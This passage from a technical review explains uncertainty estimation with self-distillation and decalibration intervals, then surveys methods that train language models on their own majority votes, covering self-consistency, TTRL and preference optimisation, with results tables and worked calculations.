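| Model | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74.6% | 1.11 | 12.0% | 81.8% |
| Self-distribution distillation | 75.7% | 0.87 | 2.5% | 86.0% |
| Ensemble of five | 79.3% | 0.76 | 1.4% | 87.2% |
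| Plain student | 77.9% | 0.91 | 10.4% | 79.8% |

The self-distilled network, which used no ensemble, achieved 69% of the ensemble's improvement in log-likelihood and 78% of its improvement in detection. It did better than the plain student on both, but its accuracy was 2.2 points lower. This suggests that the separately trained networks contributed mainly to accuracy. The paper acknowledges that adjusting the temperature after training can easily lower the other models' calibration error too.

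The noise is also a weaker source of disagreement than separate training. Knowledge uncertainty, which measures disagreement, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 81.2%, compared with 87.7% for data uncertainty, so the improvement in detection didn't come from knowledge uncertainty.

The researchers then trained five self-distilled networks and distilled them into one student that outputs a bell curve over Dirichlet parameters. This student had a log-likelihood penalty of 0.77 and a calibration error of 1.4%, nearly matching the ordinary ensemble on both. Despite its excellent probabilities, it measured disagreement poorly. Its knowledge uncertainty detected house numbers at only 74.5%, compared with 90.1% for its data uncertainty.

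### Intervals from one trained network

In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) obtain probability intervals from a trained network without changing its weights. They add a constant t to the network's score for one class on every training example, which changes the overall likelihood of the correct labels. They then find the lowest and highest t that keep this likelihood at or above a chosen fraction α of its original value, such as 0.95. Applying these two shifts to a new input gives the lower and upper probability of that class. If a network gives "cat" 0.7 and the two shifts are −0.5 and 0.5, the interval is 0.59 to 0.79.

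For a network trained on CIFAR-10, decalibration intervals with α = 0.95 detected house numbers with an AUROC of 88.5%. An ensemble of five scored 94.3% using the same lowest-to-highest intervals that Wang and colleagues' student copies, and two other interval methods built on five networks scored 93.8%. A Bayesian version with five members scored 84.3%. Decalibration is sensitive to α, and its score fell to 41.5%, worse than chance, when α was 0.6.

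The stronger ensembles probably win because the construction applies the same shifts to every input. Two images with the same predicted probabilities therefore always get the same intervals, even if the members of an ensemble would agree on one and disagree on the other.

The method's main advantage is speed. Training took about 2,100 seconds, compared with 21,400 for ten networks, and prediction took 1.5 seconds instead of 11.4. It can also be applied to large pre-trained models that few developers could train several times, such as CLIP, which matches images with text. The intervals can still be useful despite the weaker detection. When Hofman and colleagues compared them with the range of labels that people gave to CIFAR-10 images, decalibration balanced narrow intervals against coverage of the human answers better than the five-network method that had scored 94.3% on detection.

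For detection alone, other single-network methods did better on house numbers. Evidential deep learning, one of the label-trained methods that Bengs and colleagues criticise, scored 93.8%. The size of its reported uncertainty may be arbitrary, but that uncertainty can still rank images usefully. Deep deterministic uncertainty, which measures how typical a network's internal features are of its training data, scored 97.3%, above the 95.7% for intervals from twenty networks. But on CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training photographs, deep deterministic uncertainty scored 87.3%, below the 90.5% for intervals from five networks.

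## Training a language model on its own majority votes

A single language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Self-consistency samples several worked solutions from the model and takes the most common final answer. As with an ensemble, accuracy usually rises and computation grows with the number of samples. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which introduced the method, reports that 5 or 10 samples give most of the benefit. It also suggests fine-tuning the model on the results, so that a single run gives a more accurate answer. Later methods do this in several ways, all using the model's own majority vote as the teacher.

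### Samples that share the same mistakes

The members of an ensemble have different weights, so they can make different mistakes. The samples in a self-consistency vote all come from the same weights and follow the same distribution over final answers. Drawing more samples gives a more precise estimate of the model's most probable answer, but it adds no predictions from a different model. In ensemble terms, there is only one member, so knowledge uncertainty is zero and the votes split only because of the model's data uncertainty.

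Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of five samples is right when three, four or five of them are right, which has a probability of 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683. The table compares this with a question on which each sample is right 40% of the time.

| Chance that one sample is right | 5 votes | 25 votes |
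|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

When a model's most probable answer is wrong, taking more votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate this problem from sampling error. Let V be the chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's most probable answer. With two possible answers, the vote's error rate is V if the most probable answer is right and 1 − V if it is wrong. More samples reduce V, so the error rate approaches 0 on the first kind of question and 1 on the second. Nobody can tell from the votes alone which kind a question is.

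With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with fewer than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. An answer that appears in 30% of samples will win a large enough vote if no other answer exceeds 10%.

### Fine-tuning on majority solutions

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, sampled 32 worked solutions to each training question from PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model. They kept every solution that reached the majority answer, without checking whether that answer was correct, and fine-tuned the model on them. They tested it on other questions from the same data sets, both with a single answer per question and with a majority vote over 32 answers.

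For this kind of training, the share of the gain retained becomes

share = (one pass after training − one pass before) / (vote before training − one pass before)

| Data set | One pass: before → after | Vote: before → after | Share of the voting gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% → 73.5% | 74.4% → 82.1% | 95% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 70.6% → 76.2% | 78.2% → 83.0% | 74% |
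| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.2% → 88.3% | 88.7% → 89.8% | 89% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 86.4% → 93.0% | 90.0% → 94.4% | 183% |
| ANLI-A2 (whether a sentence follows) | 58.9% → 65.3% | 64.5% → 66.5% | 114% |
| ANLI-A3 (whether a sentence follows) | 60.6% → 67.3% | 63.4% → 67.9% | 239% |

On three data sets, a single answer from the trained model was more accurate, on average, than the majority vote that had supplied its training data. The model must therefore have learned something besides the outcome of the vote, perhaps just by becoming familiar with the kind of question. Training a comparison model on unselected solutions would have shown how much of the gain came from voting, but Huang and colleagues did not do this.

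Training on the majority answers without the worked solutions brought one-pass accuracy on GSM8K to only 61.6%. The same solutions also raised the accuracy of smaller PaLM models, from 5.0% to 33.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 29.7% to 57.4% for the 62-billion-parameter model.

Voting still helped after training, but by less. On GSM8K, it had added 17.9 points before training and added 8.6 afterwards.

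### Preferring common answers to rare ones

Fine-tuning on majority solutions gives the model examples to imitate but none to avoid. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used both. They sampled eight solutions per question and paired one that reached the commonest answer, y⁺, with one that reached the rarest, y⁻. Training then raised the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻:

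loss = −w · log σ( β · log[ q(y⁺)/q₀(y⁺) ] − β · log[ q(y⁻)/q₀(y⁻) ] ) − (αw / length of y⁺) · log q(y⁺)

Here q is the probability under the model in training, q₀ is the probability under the model at the start of the round, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms. The weight w is the difference in votes divided by the number of samples, so the model learns less from a close vote. A split of seven to one gives 0.75, and five to three gives 0.25. Setting w to 1 for every pair lowered GSM8K accuracy after one round from 61.0% to 58.5%.

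Prasad and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama for two rounds. They also reran Huang and colleagues' method on the same models. Each cell below gives one-pass accuracy, the accuracy of a vote of eight and, in brackets, the share of the voting gain retained.

| Model and data | Before training | Fine-tuned on majority solutions | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, GSM8K | 41.2% / 51.8% | 56.7% / 62.6% (146%) | 63.9% / 71.1% (214%) |
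| Llama-3, MATH | 14.5% / 18.2% | 17.0% / 20.2% (67%) | 19.7% / 24.6% (141%) |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 43.1% / 59.6% | 52.4% / 60.4% (56%) | 64.2% / 75.1% (128%) |
| Llama-3.1, MATH | 15.7% / 24.6% | 15.9% / 22.6% (3%) | 23.2% / 30.1% (84%) |

MATH consists of high-school competition problems. The shares in the first row are uncertain because Prasad and colleagues give the starting vote as 51.8% in one place and 58.8% in another. With the higher figure, the shares would be 88% and 129%, closer to those for Llama-3.1.

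Training on preferences worked better than imitation in every row. For Llama-3, it also came within a point of a similar method that used the correct answers to choose the pairs. That method reached 64.3% on GSM8K and 20.3% on MATH. In the second round, voted accuracy fell slightly on both data sets for Llama-3 but kept rising for Llama-3.1.

### Agreement as a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority vote. For each question, the method samples 64 solutions from the model and takes the most common answer as the label. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The method repeats the vote during training, so the labels can improve as the model does. It trains on the test questions themselves,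 without their correct answers.

Training on its own majority votes raised the one-pass accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition. Before training, the vote was right on about 37% of these questions, so the gain from training was roughly 113% of the gain from voting. This percentage is imprecise because AIME has only 30 questions and the vote used a higher sampling temperature than the one-pass test. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 83.4% on 500 problems from MATH, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Voted accuracy also improved with training and stayed above one-pass accuracy.

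Some of these gains probably came from learning to finish an answer properly. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model on MATH problems grouped by difficulty. Before training, it scored 25.9% on the easiest group and 36.3% on the middle one, so difficulty cannot have been its main obstacle. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct. Fixing such faults raises one-pass accuracy without improving reasoning, which helps to explain shares above 100%.

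A model can learn from majority votes that are wrong on 63% of questions because, as Zuo and colleagues point out, 92% of the rewards were still correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer accounted for only 16.6% of samples. Most wrong answers therefore differed from the label, even when the label was also wrong, and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

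When the majority vote is wrong, the share of correct rewards can make the rewards look better than they are. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten samples contain three 5s, one 7 and six other wrong answers. If 5 is the most common answer, it becomes the label, so the 5s get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Six of the ten rewards are correct, but all six are 0s for the other wrong answers. The only positive rewards go to a wrong answer, and the correct answer gets 0. Any benefit from training on this question has to come from what it teaches the model about other questions.

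### How the winning answer takes over

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this kind of reward leads. If the majority answer has a probability of p, one complete update raises it to

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

where β now sets how strongly training resists moving away from the current model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, 83% and 93% in three updates. Real training steps go only part of the way, but in the same direction. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct. He and colleagues prove that if the majority never changes, its probability approaches 1 and that of every other answer approaches 0.

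The assumption matters because training on one question can change the majority on another, which is how a trained model can do better than its original vote. He and colleagues trained a model separately on six problems, using a reward based on confidence instead of votes. The solution with the highest reward was mostly wrong on all six, yet the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on.

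Over longer training, the errors in the majority votes outweighed the gains. He et al. trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, rewarding agreement with the majority worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, agreement kept rising while accuracy fell, and training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings. Training on small data sets avoided this collapse, which fits the good results Zuo et al. reported on short tests.

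Wang and colleagues ran test-time reinforcement learning on five models and six data sets, and reported results for the final model rather than the best checkpoint. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 cases, fell in four, and training collapsed in three. All four declines were on multiple-choice tests, where wrong votes are spread over fewer possible answers. The largest decline was from 39.5% to 10.9%.

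### Confidence, variety and rare correct answers

Before training, the majority's share of the vote is a useful sign of confidence. Huang and colleagues found it well calibrated on GSM8K, and Prasad and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.92 between vote share and accuracy. Training on the vote rewards agreement directly, so the share rises whether or not the answers improve. *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that, for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, the share grew much faster with rewards based on the vote than with rewards based on correct answers. It soon reached its ceiling, without a matching gain in accuracy. Once nearly every question gets a unanimous vote, the share can no longer separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

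The original studies by Huang, Prasad and Zuo and their colleagues did not measure calibration after training. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, though its rewards used the correct answers instead of majority votes. The model's average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Vote rewards might harm calibration more because they also reward confident mistakes, but this is an inference.

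Signs of lost variety are easier to find. Huang and colleagues found that majority voting worked best at a sampling temperature of 0.7 before training and 1.2 after, which they believe is because the model's output had become less varied. Prasad and colleagues had to draw eight extra samples at a temperature of 1.2 to find answers that disagreed with the majority.

Lost variety matters most when a separate checker, such as a program that tests solutions, can pick out a correct answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 10%, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 32 samples will contain it. If training cuts the probability to 0.1%, that chance falls to 3%. One-pass accuracy on such a question would drop by less than 10 points, and voted accuracy might not change, so neither measure shows the full loss.

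### Training on the full vote shares

In plain ensemble distillation, soft labels preserve the probabilities of answers that did not win. When a model is its own teacher, however, the improvement from voting comes from discarding those answers. Suppose eight samples split 4–3–1 between three answers, and these shares match the model's probabilities. A student that starts as a copy of the model already assigns these answers probabilities of 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%, so training it on the full shares changes nothing on average.

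He et al. describe EMPO, a method that still takes the shares into account by rewarding each answer according to the size of the group that agrees with it. With β = 1, their update formula gives the following probabilities for the two kinds of reward.

| Reward | Answer with 4 votes | Answer with 3 votes | Answer with 1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 for the winner, 0 for the rest | 73% | 20% | 7% |
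| Each answer's vote share | 55% | 36% | 9% |

Rewarding each answer by its share of the votes slows the concentration but does not stop it, since the leading answer still gains the most. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also argues for using the whole distribution of answers. It proves that a majority-vote reward cannot carry more information about correctness than the sampled answers do. This result does not show how much information is lost, but the paper notes that on hard problems the correct answer is often not the most common one.

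*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) distills the majority's solutions back into the model, using minority solutions as a contrast. Training on the consensus alone improved accuracy on a competition test early on, then caused a severe decline. Adding the contrast made the decline more gradual.

### When the vote is a poor teacher

In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often voting replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. They tested two small models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, at full precision and compressed to 4 bits per weight. For each of 200 problems per data set, they compared the model's single most likely answer with the majority vote of five sampled answers.

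| Model and data | Single answer | Vote of five | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B, GSM8K | 37.5% | 44.5% | 11.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen 0.5B, GSM8K | 39.0% | 40.5% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| Qwen 0.5B, MATH | 18.0% | 19.5% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 0.5B compressed, MATH | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

Voting helped in seven of the eight combinations tested, though sometimes by very little. In the last row, where it hurt, voting made 14 correct answers wrong and corrected 8, a difference that could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that voting spoils some correct answers, since it did so on 3% to 10.5% of problems in every combination.

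Yang and colleagues did not train on these votes, but their results suggest that a student of the full-precision Qwen model on GSM8K would have a voting gain of 1.5 points to learn from, and that 59.5% of its labels would be wrong. In 80% to 90% of the cases where voting replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes. Requiring at least half the votes, as Prasad and colleagues did, would remove those cases, but it would also remove 72% of all the problems for the Qwen model. Prasad and colleagues found the same trade-off on MATH, where raising the threshold from 50% to 70% of the votes cut the training pairs from 1,800 to 700 and accuracy after one round from 17.4% to 14.8%.

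### Better labels than a plain vote

In 42% to 67% of the spoiled cases, the correct answer was among the five samples but lost the vote, so a better way of choosing among the samples could produce a better teacher. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking model to choose among the sampled answers, using their frequency, their meaning and the consistency of the reasoning behind them. It was more accurate than plain voting for the same amount of computation. They used it to answer questions and did not train a student on its choices.

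Other methods correct the labels during training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks solutions with an outside tool, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. Of the two, only the outside check adds information the model did not already have.

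Another source of new information is a vote among several models, which restores the differing parameters of an ensemble. RLCCF, a method described by He and colleagues, gives more influence to consistent models by weighting each model's votes in proportion to how often it gives its most common answer. Suppose three models give ten answers each. One gives A eight times and B twice, and the other two each give B five times, C four times and A once. B wins a plain count by 12 votes to 10, but A wins the weighted count by 74 to 66. The weighting helps only if consistent models are more often right, and training on votes makes consistency a weaker sign of correctness.

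In a debate, the models read one another's solutions and revise their own before the final vote. A student can train on the agreed answer or the revised solutions, just as it can on a majority answer. The exchange may expose mistakes that would go unnoticed in an independent vote, but it also makes the final votes depend on one another. Unanimity after a debate is therefore weaker evidence than unanimity among models that answered independently.
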